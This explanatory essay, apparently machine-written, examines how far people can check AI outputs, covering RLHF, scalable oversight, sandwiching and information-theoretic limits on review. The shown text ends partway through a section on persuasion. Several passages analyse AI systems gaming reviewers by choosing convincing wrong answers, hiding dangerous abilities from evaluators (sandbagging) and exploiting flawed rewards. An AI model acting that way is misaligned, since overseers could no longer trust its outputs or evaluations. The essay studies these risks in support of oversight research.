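# Limits on what people can verify in AI outputs, and how persuasive systems weaken human review

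## What it means to check an answer from a more capable system

Human review of AI output means a person accepts, rejects or grades what an AI system produced before anyone relies on it. Companies use it to train their models, to decide whether to release them, and to keep AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) from doing damage. Review assumes that the reviewer can tell good output from bad. This assumption was easier to accept when systems were weak than it is when a system knows more than its reviewer or works much faster.

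A programmer has ten minutes to approve a 2,000-line code change that an AI agent wrote. That is 0.3 seconds a line, which is too little time to read it properly. She will read the agent's summary, see that the tests pass, and open the two or three files where a mistake would hurt most before deciding whether to approve the change. The agent may have read far more of the code than she ever has, and it will probably have another change ready before she finishes with this one. The difference between them in knowledge, skill or speed is the capability gap. The wider it is, the less clear it becomes how much assurance her approval provides.

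### Three uses of review

Developers use people's judgments of answers to train language models. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences, typically by showing someone two answers and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score each one with the reward model in place of human raters, and adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. Raters' random mistakes mostly average out, but the language model is rewarded for answers that fit their consistent mistakes, such as preferring a confident tone.

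Roughly 50,000 people had access to the human feedback platforms of the AI company Anthropic between May 2025 and April 2026, and they produced about 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That is about 2,700 exchanges per person.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem whose solution is known, developers reward the model for passing the check, without a human rater. For work that a program can only partly check, such as medical or legal advice, they increasingly use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes these in detail. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things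 the answer should avoid. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that collects 8 points out of a possible 10 and triggers a penalty of 2 earns 0.6. Plesner and colleagues rank highest an "oracle" that returns the true verdict on every criterion, but they call it unattainable. Human annotators and language models only approximate it.

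Before a release, reviewers infer from a sample of a model's behaviour how it will behave for everyone else. People do less of this review than one might expect. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model search them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. When it tested whether the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, it used only automated tests and skipped the sessions with human experts, reasoning that this model was not at the frontier. Expert review takes a lot of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models on tasks from their own research organisation by the standard they expect of human work, and they say this took more effort than most standard benchmarks.

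Even a large sample of an AI agent's possible actions leaves many unchecked. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to an agent that works without step-by-step instructions. They conclude that someone has to judge the agent's actions while it runs.

In the programmer's case, a person approves an action before the system takes it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this role to aviation, where the person in the loop must prevent unintended harm, and to autonomous weapons, where that person must authorise consequential acts. The programmer's approval can also become training data. A single mistake matters much less in training, where a wrong label is one among millions, than when an agent is wrongly allowed to delete a database, which may be impossible to undo.

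### Two errors

A reviewer can reject good output or approve bad output. Suppose the programmer's team receives 1,000 AI-written changes, and 100 of them contain a serious fault. The reviewers approve 40 of the faulty changes and reject 45 of the 900 sound ones. Their false acceptance rate, the share of bad outputs they approve, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. (In papers, this is often called the false positive rate, because an approval counts as the positive result.) Their false rejection rate, the share of good outputs they reject, is 45 out of 900, or 5%.

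Neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate means much alone, because a reviewer can get the first to zero by rejecting everything and the second to zero by approving everything.

Users of the code care about a different figure, the share of approved changes that are faulty. Here it is 40 of 895, or about 4.5%. It changes with the quality of the system even if the reviewers perform the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes had been faulty, the same reviewers would have approved about 4 of them, and the code would look healthy. A small number of bad approvals is therefore weak evidence that review works, because there may have been few faults to catch.

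### When checking is easier than producing

The hope that people can supervise a stronger system starts from the observation that people can often check work they could not have done. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the completed grid takes a minute or two, no matter who filled it in. The reviewer only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once.

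NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if finding one may take very long. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly (the conjecture P ≠ NP). *Oversight*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, extends the pattern to everyday life: comparing phones is easier than designing one, and reviewing research is less work than producing it.

The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that NP can't show that checking is generally easier than solving, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The post's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Writing such a program is easy, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

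Commenters doubted that this matters for delegating work. They argued that a customer who asks for a program that halts and receives one she can't understand will send it back and ask for a simpler one. The original poster replied that this works much less well when the supplier may be looking for cases that will fool her. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error, and writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given program is secure.

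The main critic granted the point about software but attributed it to the reviewer having to check every place where an attacker could have hidden a fault. Confirming a fault is usually quick once someone has pointed it out, and a second AI system could do that. Debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, builds on this idea. The critic had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and thought lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. But people devised those tricks, and it is an open question whether the same is true of flaws that a somewhat superhuman system would devise. Another commenter raised a different worry, which seems right, that a reviewer can confirm one reported fault after another and still have no reason to believe that none are left.

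How hard an answer is to check also depends a lot on what comes with it. A computer can multiply two large primes in a moment. Recognising the result as a product of two primes is very hard with only the number, but easy with the two primes as well. Extra material that makes an answer easy to check is called a certificate.

Reviewers can't check some answers in time, because the evidence doesn't exist yet or they don't have access to it. The results of a thirty-year pension plan will emerge over thirty years, but the reviewer has to decide this week. A reviewer needs access to a company's customer records to check a claim that they contain no trace of a break-in, however clever the reviewer is.

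People can train a system whose individual steps they cannot judge, as long as the final result is easy to check. In her 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra observed that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. But each game ends with a winner, which is all the signal that training needs. Cotra was concerned with what she called fuzzy tasks, such as health advice, where no simple rule produces such a signal and people have to judge the answers themselves.

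### Too hard, or too costly

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, another forum post, argues that the number of actions AI systems take is a more central problem than output no human could understand, which discussions of the capability gap tend to focus on. People could eventually understand any particular action if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do that for every one.

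Suppose the programmer would need two working days to read the 2,000-line change carefully. She could do it, but a team that accepts twenty such changes a day would need forty people who do nothing but read. In practice the team settles, openly or not, on a budget of human labour per action, and that budget determines how subtle a fault can be before reviewers miss it. An action so subtle that checking it would use up the whole project's budget is beyond review in either sense. The post predicts that much of the danger will come earlier, from systems not much smarter than people. The whole project's budget would probably be enough to expose a harmful action by such a system, but the ordinary budget per action might well not be.

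One reader asked what "understanding" an action would mean. The answer in the comments was that a reviewer of a code change needs to know how good the proposed solution is and whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole, but doesn't need to know the best possible solution. That still requires some understanding of the code base, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change.

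If cost is the obstacle, developers might train on far fewer verdicts and pay much more for each, which makes sense if stronger models learn more from every verdict. The post also distinguishes throughput problems (too few verdicts for the money) from latency problems (verdicts that arrive too late). An agent that must wait a day for permission loses most of its speed advantage, which creates steady pressure to shorten the check.

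Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, take the same view of AI companies' own work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. That seems right for code, but it does not apply to the pension plan or the customer records, where the output lacks the evidence reviewers need and more time spent reading it would not help.

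### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. Definitions of the term have tended to emphasize either the limited supply of human oversight or the gap in ability. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) covers both obstacles, describing an overseer who has far fewer resources than the system and cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

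Most of the proposed methods use AI to strengthen the judge, for example by giving a weaker overseer more computing power or having capable systems debate one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

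These methods are hard to test because an experimenter needs the right answers to score the judge, and nobody knows them if the system is more capable than everyone. Cotra's essay proposed a way around this, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The weaker group tries to supervise the model, and the stronger group's judgment is the standard to match. In one of her examples, people who cannot program try to get a coding model to perform as well as it does with feedback from expert engineers. In another, people who are fluent in either English or French but barely know the other try to train a model to translate between them.

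Bowman and colleagues turned this into a protocol. The non-experts may question the model, retrain it or compare its answers with each other, but they may not get help from the experts or use anything the experts have already written. Once the non-experts are convinced that the model does the task reliably, they stop, and the experts examine it and compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because if a system surpassed all experts, nobody could tell when the method had failed. Their own 2022 trial was looser, since participants could only chat with a fixed model and an answer key replaced the experts.

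Sandwiching gives researchers a known right answer, but it only measures whether help can bring novices up to the level of experts. Researchers then have to infer what the same help would do for experts facing a system more capable than they are. The two cases may differ, because novices lack something people can learn, while what the experts lack may not be learnable. Sandwiching also needs tasks on which experts still beat the model, and these get scarcer as models improve.

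### Measuring a verdict in bits

Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, makes it possible to combine a reviewer's two error rates into one quantity. Its unit is the bit, the amount a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A fair coin that has landed out of sight leaves one bit of uncertainty. Entropy is the measure of that uncertainty, and for a coin that lands heads with probability p it is

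H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This gives 1 for a fair coin and 0.47 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, since a guess of heads would usually be right.

Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and calls out the result, but misreads it one time in ten. The listener has 1 bit of uncertainty before the call and 0.47 bits after it. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the coin and the call, which is how much one reveals about the other. It would be zero if the friend misread the coin half the time, but a full bit if the friend were always wrong, because a listener who knew this could reverse every call. So mutual information measures how much someone could work out from the reports, not whether the reports are true.

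Channel capacity is the most mutual information a channel can carry per use, across all possible mixes of inputs. For this friend it is 0.53 bits, which the fair coin reaches. With the coin that favours heads, the friend sees just as well but conveys only 0.21 bits, because the outcome was less uncertain to begin with.

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer, with whether the answer is right in place of the coin and the reviewer's verdict in place of the call. On the team above, one change in ten was faulty, so each change carried 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Reviewers accepted 40% of faulty changes and rejected 5% of sound ones, so a verdict removed 0.13 bits on average, a little over a quarter of the uncertainty. A bare yes or no can't convey more than one bit, however long the reviewer spent on it. A written critique can convey much more, such as where the fault lies, but only as much as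 the reviewer found out.

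## Limits from information theory on what a reviewer can learn

A verdict can't carry more about whether an answer is right than the reviewer found out. The data-processing inequality makes this exact. Let C be whether the answer is right, E everything the reviewer has to go on, including what she knew beforehand, and V her verdict. If she reaches V from E alone, then

I(C; V) ≤ I(C; E),

where I(C; V) is the mutual information between C and V. She can think about E for a minute or for a month, and I(C; E) stays the same. Only more evidence can raise it.

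The programmer with ten minutes to review a 2,000-line change has the agent's summary, the test results and two or three files. Suppose that 40 of every 100 faulty changes look exactly like sound ones in this material. If she approves the sound changes that look this way, she also approves those 40 faulty ones, so her false acceptance rate is at least 40%, however carefully she reads the same material. She could reject everything that looks this way, but she would then reject the sound changes too. Opening another file might help, because it adds to E.

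An experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026) shows how much can depend on what reviewers see. Nine non-experts judged whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to do its task. They saw the text it wrote but not the log of the tools it used. The system had complied in 15 of the sessions, and the majority of the nine recognised none of them. Six leading language models judged the same text, choosing among three categories, and were right 40–53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. An automatic audit of the log was at least 95% accurate on a simpler two-way version of the question. No judge, human or machine, can recover information that the text doesn't contain. But the models seem to have learned more from the text than the people did (the figures aren't strictly comparable), so missing information probably explains only part of the people's failure.

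### From missing bits to errors

Fano's inequality converts a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. If M possibilities are equally likely and the evidence carries I bits about which one is true, any method of picking one fails with probability at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

Suppose a fault could have any of 1,024 equally likely causes, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and the evidence supplies 3 bits of information about the cause. The reviewer then names the wrong cause at least 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 60% of the time.

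She may do much worse than that, depending on the form the 3 bits take. An informant who names the right cause 40% of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, gives her about 3 bits, and if she follows him, she will be wrong 60% of the time. Three reliable yes-or-no answers also give her 3 bits, but they leave 128 causes to choose from, so a guess will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

With only two possibilities, right or wrong, the formula gives a minimum error rate of zero or less, which is no limit at all. A sharper version requires the entropy H of the error rate to be at least the uncertainty that remains after the verdict. On the programmer's team, each change carried 0.47 bits of uncertainty and a verdict removed 0.13, which leaves 0.34. An error rate of 6.3% has that entropy, so nobody could do better than 6.3% with verdicts this informative. The team gets 85 of 1,000 changes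 wrong, or 8.5%.

Identifying the one faulty line among 2,000 takes about 11 bits of information, while deciding whether to approve the change takes at most one. This is part of the appeal of cross-examination, where an opposing AI system points to the faulty step and the judge only has to rule on that step.

### What a test can certify

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) derives a similar limit without using probabilities. It assumes that a person's response to an input depends only on how they perceive it. Perception therefore sorts inputs into cells of inputs that look identical to that person, who must judge everything in a cell the same way.

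Mahran gives the example of a judge who grades worked solutions by their final digit. A solution has valid or flawed reasoning and ends in a digit from 0 to 9, so there are twenty kinds of solution. The judge can distinguish only ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed kind with the same final digit. However long the grading instructions are, the judge can't treat the two kinds in a group differently.

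Now the judge tests an AI system. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends an input and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge as the input did. Consider three systems:

- One reads both the reasoning and the digit. It can pass on all twenty inputs by replying with a valid solution that has the right digit.
- Another reads only the digit. It can give exactly the same replies and pass as well.
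- A third reads only the digit and mistakes every 8 for a 3. It has to answer a solution ending in 8 and one ending in 3 identically, so it fails on one of them.

A pass on every input shows that the system draws at least the distinctions the judge draws. It doesn't show how many more the system draws, because the first two systems look alike. Mahran also proves that no other test this judge can grade would show more about which distinctions a system draws.

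This matters most when a company wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a system perceives more than its evaluator does, it can in principle behave exactly as a weaker system would, and the evaluator can't distinguish the two by their behaviour, even with harder questions. A poor score is therefore evidence of inability only if the evaluator assumes the system tried.

Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning would let the two judges together tell all twenty kinds of solution apart, and a system that passed would have shown that it reads the reasoning. In general, an extra reviewer helps only by seeing a difference that the others miss, so ten people who read the same summary in the same way are no better than one. A record that the system can't write to, like the tool log in *The Compliance Gap*, is more useful than another explanation from the system.

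The theorem needs strong assumptions. The same input must always get the same reply, with nothing carried over from earlier tests, and the boundaries between cells must be sharp. The evaluator must also try every input, which is impossible in practice, and Mahran gives no estimate of how many inputs it takes to find a pair that the system confuses. Random replies weaken the floor a little, because a system that can't tell two inputs apart may then pass on both, with probability at most 1/4, or at most 1/4ᵐ if the evaluator tries each input m times. On concealment, the proof shows only that a suitable set of replies exists. The system would still need to know how its evaluator perceives things, be able to compute the replies, and have some reason to give them.

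The theorem also covers only the behaviour of an unmodified model. In an experiment Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform, and scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The theorem doesn't apply to this method because the noise changes the model.

The proofs are short and follow almost directly from the definitions, so it matters little that the paper is one person's preprint. Using I(C; E) would have led to much the same conclusion for the judge of final digits. The theory's floor is less useful than its missing ceiling, because copying counts as perceiving. As Mahran concedes, a language model that can repeat its prompt word for word passes the echo test without understanding any of it.

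### Human feedback as a narrow channel

The same reasoning applies to training on people's preferences. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the person as a channel with two stages. What the person wants first becomes a judgment in their head, which then becomes a click or a rating. By the data-processing inequality, the click or rating can't carry more information about what the person wants than the stage with the lower capacity can transmit.

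Cao combines this with Fano's inequality to get a minimum error for the trained system. With 1,024 equally likely things the person might want and 3 bits of feedback, the minimum is the 60% given earlier. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't bring a system's error below this minimum.

That conclusion assumes that the system gets one piece of feedback for each target, but developers usually collect many judgments about the same thing, such as what makes a summary good. If three people with independent errors each supply 3 bits about the same target, the total can reach 9 bits, and Fano's minimum drops to 1 − (9 + 1)/10 = 0. The limit returns if they all overlook the same thing, because a thousand clicks that express one mistaken impression carry no more information than the impression does. The argument is therefore convincing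 about blind spots that reviewers share, but much less convincing about the number of labels.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lets information add up over labels and works out how much each one contributes. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds that people prefer one answer equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Xing replaces this with

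log odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the quality difference the reviewer would find after considering everything relevant, β is how much attention the reviewer gives the comparison, and η is a habit such as preferring the longer answer.

If the votes split evenly, the answers may be about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or one may contain a serious flaw that hardly anyone notices, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". A standard reward model treats both cases as a tie. More votes of the same kind don't separate them, because many combinations of quality, attention and habit produce the same percentages. When β and η are both zero, each vote has a full bit of entropy, like a coin toss, but carries no information about which answer is better.

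As reviewers' attention β falls, the number of votes needed grows roughly as 1/β². If Δ is 1 and there is no habit, then with β = 1 the better answer gets 73% of votes, and identifying it with at most a 5% risk of error takes at least 4 votes. With β = 0.1 it gets 52.5% of votes, and the minimum rises to about 325. With β = 0 no number of votes is enough.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, answer A is best, B second and C worst, and most people choose correctly in every pair. But a large majority prefers B to C, while only a small majority prefers A to B or to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three results ranks B above A, because B's big win over C raises its score so much.

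Real votes provide only weak evidence of inattention. Xing looked at Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and kept 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation (in squared log odds) was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model could reproduce it. Simulations with sampling noise alone averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them reached 4.2%. However, the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and pooling different questions and voters can also produce cycles. The votes therefore don't prove inattention, and Xing doesn't claim that they do.

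### Dividing up a small amount of attention

If reviewers can study only a few outputs closely, a quick look at all of them can help decide which. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, models this as cheap screening of K items followed by careful verification of B. Let p be the share of items worth verifying and J the number of bits that the screening score reveals about whether an item is one of them. Among the items selected, the share worth verifying is then at most

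p + √((ln 2 / 2) · J · K / B).

Suppose the programmer's team screens 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, and reads 50 carefully. If they picked the 50 at random, they would find about 5 faulty changes. If they picked them using a screening score that gives only 0.01 bits of information about whether each change is faulty, they could find at most 18, or 36% of the 50. So even a poor screen might more than triple the number of faulty changes they find.

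It often falls far short of that. When the team can read only a tiny fraction of the changes, the gain depends on whether the score occasionally picks out items far more suspicious than the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, screening more items soon adds very little. The model also leaves out adversaries. A system whose faulty changes look especially harmless could make the screen worse than picking at random.

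Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives a limit on communication rather than attention. For N people and AI systems to agree on M objectives to within ε, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows at least as fast as M N² log(1/ε), even if all of them are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. This limit is serious when the objectives are a very long list of human values. It is hardly an obstacle to ordinary review, since for one reviewer and one system with ten objectives and a tolerance of 1%, the expression comes to about 270 bits, roughly a short line of text.

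Nayebi also considers two parties whose beliefs differ only slightly, for instance about a very rare state of the world. In one kind of protocol, the parties estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, and the number of samples they need grows in inverse proportion to the difference. He concludes that oversight should concentrate on the states where errors do the most harm, because checking all states evenly will miss the rare ones.

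### Rare errors

If a system errs with probability e, the chance of seeing no error in n independent samples is (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is small, n must be at least about 3/e for this chance to be 5% or less. So a reviewer who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 samples with no errors.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only half, they need 60,000 clean samples, because the errors they notice are half as frequent. If they catch none, every sample looks clean and no number is enough. At two working days for each careful reading, 30,000 samples would take one person about 250 years.

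To use the sum, a team has to know its catch rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting faults and measuring how many reviewers find. This works for faults similar to the planted ones, but it gives no estimate for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, which may be the kinds a more capable system produces.

The catch rate may also fall as systems improve and errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites earlier research in which human inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. Suppose the error rate to rule out drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 while the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. The number of clean samples needed then rises twentyfold, from 5,000 to 100,000. It would have risen tenfold if the catch rate had stayed at 60%. A higher volume of submissions can also increase the number of harmful approvals. In the paper's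 example, developers who use AI send a review agency three times as many applications as before, and harmful approvals rise by 50% even though the agency makes mistakes half as often.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, finds a similar threshold for checking calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. No method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate e with fewer than about 1/e labelled samples, since even 1/e samples have a 37% chance of containing no errors. Measuring miscalibration to within e takes on the order of 1/e² samples if the auditor can't choose which ones to label, and far fewer if the auditor chooses them by the model's stated confidence.

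Wang summarizes this by saying that better models are harder to audit. That is true when the auditor wants a margin of error proportional to the error rate, as someone about to use the system ten times as much would. But if the margin is fixed, say at one percentage point, a lower error rate makes auditing easier.

Another of Wang's results is stated too broadly. It concerns judges that see only a model's inputs and outputs and have no answer key. Wang imagines two worlds with identical inputs and outputs, one in which the model is well calibrated and one in which it isn't. A judge must give the same estimate in both, so it will be badly wrong in one, and Wang concludes that this holds however capable the judge is. But the two worlds can't both exist when the question determines the answer and the judge can compute it. A calculator, for example, can check sums from the inputs and outputs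 alone.

### Kolmogorov complexity and single cases

The most sweeping claim comes from *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026). The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, so that string has low complexity, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record of a million coin tosses can print that record.

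Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the safety policy as one string x. A verifier is a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. Hasan shows that, for large enough n, no such verifier can prove that a specific x both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the verifier could prove this for some string when n is a billion. Someone could then write a program that goes through all proofs until it finds one of this form, then prints the string. The program consists of a fixed part plus about 30 bits for the number one billion. Unless the fixed part is enormous, the program is far shorter than a billion bits, yet it prints a string that was proved to have no program that short.

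The theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. It rules out proving compliance and high complexity together, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the complexity part alone is enough to make such proofs impossible. For example, if a policy requires an even number of ones, half of all strings of any given length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful. A verifier can certify each compliant string by counting its ones, however complex the string is. It can't prove that the string is complex, but certifying compliance doesn't require that.

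For some policies, a program can comply without there being a proof that it does. If the policy is that a program must never halt, such programs exist for any fixed verifier. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem and doesn't require Kolmogorov complexity.

Hasan's remedy is sound in any case. Each output could come with a proof of compliance, and the reviewer would only have to check that proof. The verifier doesn't need to handle every possible output, since a team can refuse any output that arrives without a proof. The team loses some good outputs, but it doesn't approve bad ones if the verifier accepts only valid proofs and the policy captures what the team cares about.

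### Missing information and costly computation

Information theory doesn't account for the computation that reasoning requires. Whether a mathematical statement is true follows from the statement itself, so in Shannon's sense, someone who has read it lacks no information about its truth, even if proving it would take a thousand years. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't prevent her from determining whether it is true, but she lacks the computation to do so.

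In the earlier example, the product of two large primes already determines them, so a certificate that lists the primes adds zero bits, even though it makes the check easy. Counting bits therefore can't be the right way to decide what people are able to check.

Although people read slowly, a reviewer can sometimes check a very long output because she needs only one bit of information, whether the output is right. If the output is a proof, a reliable proof-checking program can give her that bit even if she hasn't read any of the proof, provided that she trusts the program and understands what the proof is supposed to establish.

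Nayebi's communication bound holds for agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi treats limited computing power separately, citing the economist Robin Hanson's 2003 result that agents can disagree because of their computing limits rather than because they have different information. For two such agents with one task, a shared starting point and a very loose standard of agreement, Nayebi's estimate of the number of steps needed to agree has trillions of digits. That estimate is an upper bound for one procedure, so a better procedure might need far fewer steps.

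In most real cases a reviewer faces both kinds of difficulty. Whether the 2,000-line change opens a security hole depends mainly on the code and the machines that run it. If she has access to both, a better tool, a well-placed objection or a proof could settle the question without new evidence. She also has to judge whether the change does what the customer wanted, which may depend on a conversation that nobody wrote down.

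## Why persuasion weakens review, in argument and in formal models

In practice, the AI system under review produces much of the reviewer's evidence, which the limits from information theory take as given. The agent that wrote the 2,000-line change also wrote the summary the programmer reads and some of the tests she relies on, and it could have written a different summary and different tests.

The argument that persuasion weakens review has four steps:

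1. The system picks its output from many that it could have produced.
2. Its choice can depend on how reviewers react, either because it anticipates their reaction or because training rewarded whatever they approved.
3. Convincing outputs therefore become more common, including convincing wrong ones.
4. An approval is then weaker evidence that the output is right, even if the reviewer works as carefully as before.

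Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, or 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Of the answers she accepts, 2.7% are wrong, compared with 20% before review.

Now suppose the system can always find a wrong answer that she will accept. She accepts all 200 wrong answers along with the same 720 right ones, so 21.7% of what she accepts is wrong. She would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without reading it. Her verdict now provides only 0.03 bits of information about whether an answer is right, down from 0.36, and a rejection is misleading because every answer she rejects is right.

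Her skill hasn't changed. The 10% was her rate on the wrong answers she used to see, and the system now gives her different ones.

The system doesn't have to be perfectly persuasive for this to happen. Suppose it drafts several wrong answers to a question, each with an independent 10% chance of passing her review, and submits one that would pass if any would. With ten drafts, she accepts a wrong answer 65% of the time, and with 22 drafts, 90% of the time. At that point she accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, so her approval is no evidence that an answer is right.

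Step 3 is the most doubtful. Being right is often the easiest way to convince someone, and if reviewers catch most errors, rewarding approval should make a system more accurate, at least at first. The argument holds only if some wrong outputs are more convincing than the right ones and the selection process is strong enough to find them.

### Selection without a motive

Step 2 can hold even if the system has no motive to deceive and no information about the reviewer, as long as it can retry rejected answers. Suppose the system in the example can only guess at the 200 hard questions, and submits a new guess each time the reviewer rejects one. If she judges each guess independently, she eventually accepts an answer to every question, and 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

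Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this using automatic tests in place of a reviewer. They had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a larger set of hidden tests on the programs that had passed. Passing programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When the researchers added a penalty for each faulty program that passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs doesn't have this problem, because more attempts can't get an invalid proof accepted.

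Picking the best of many outputs can do more damage than stopping at the first that passes. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a trained verifier chose the highest-scoring of N candidates. The true quality of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the verifier's scores kept rising. When the selection relied on running the candidates instead, quality kept improving and reached 0.83. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a similar problem among people, in which researchers try many variants of a method and report only the best result. This becomes more tempting as AI makes each attempt easier.

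Training is also a form of selection. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, where the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a score for something irrelevant.

| Output | Frequency before training | True acceptability | Irrelevant score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
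| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average acceptability is 0.74. Under the standard RLHF formula, moderate training moves the model from B to A and raises the average to about 0.86. Stronger training moves it to C, and the average falls towards 0.4. A developer who checked the reward on ordinary outputs would have found it a good guide, because C was rare among them.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which how badly a flawed reward fails under very strong optimisation depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are compared with extreme values of the true goal. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. For human review, whether reviewers severely misjudge a few outputs therefore matters more than their average error rate.

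So the argument does not require the system to have a motive or a model of the reviewer, but either would make the problem worse. Selection exploits only the reviewer's weaknesses that came up during training or among the drafts. A system that could predict a reviewer's reaction could find a convincing wrong answer to a new question on the first attempt. If it also had a motive, it might use that ability even where training had never rewarded it.

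### Persuasion without lying

Knowing exactly what a system is doing may do little to help a reviewer correct for it, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He must report the full outcome of his investigation honestly, but he chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose and why.

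Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and after a perfect one she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that incriminates all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 1,000 defendants, it incriminates 300 guilty and 300 innocent people. The judge puts each incriminated defendant's chance of guilt at exactly 50%, which is enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of all defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

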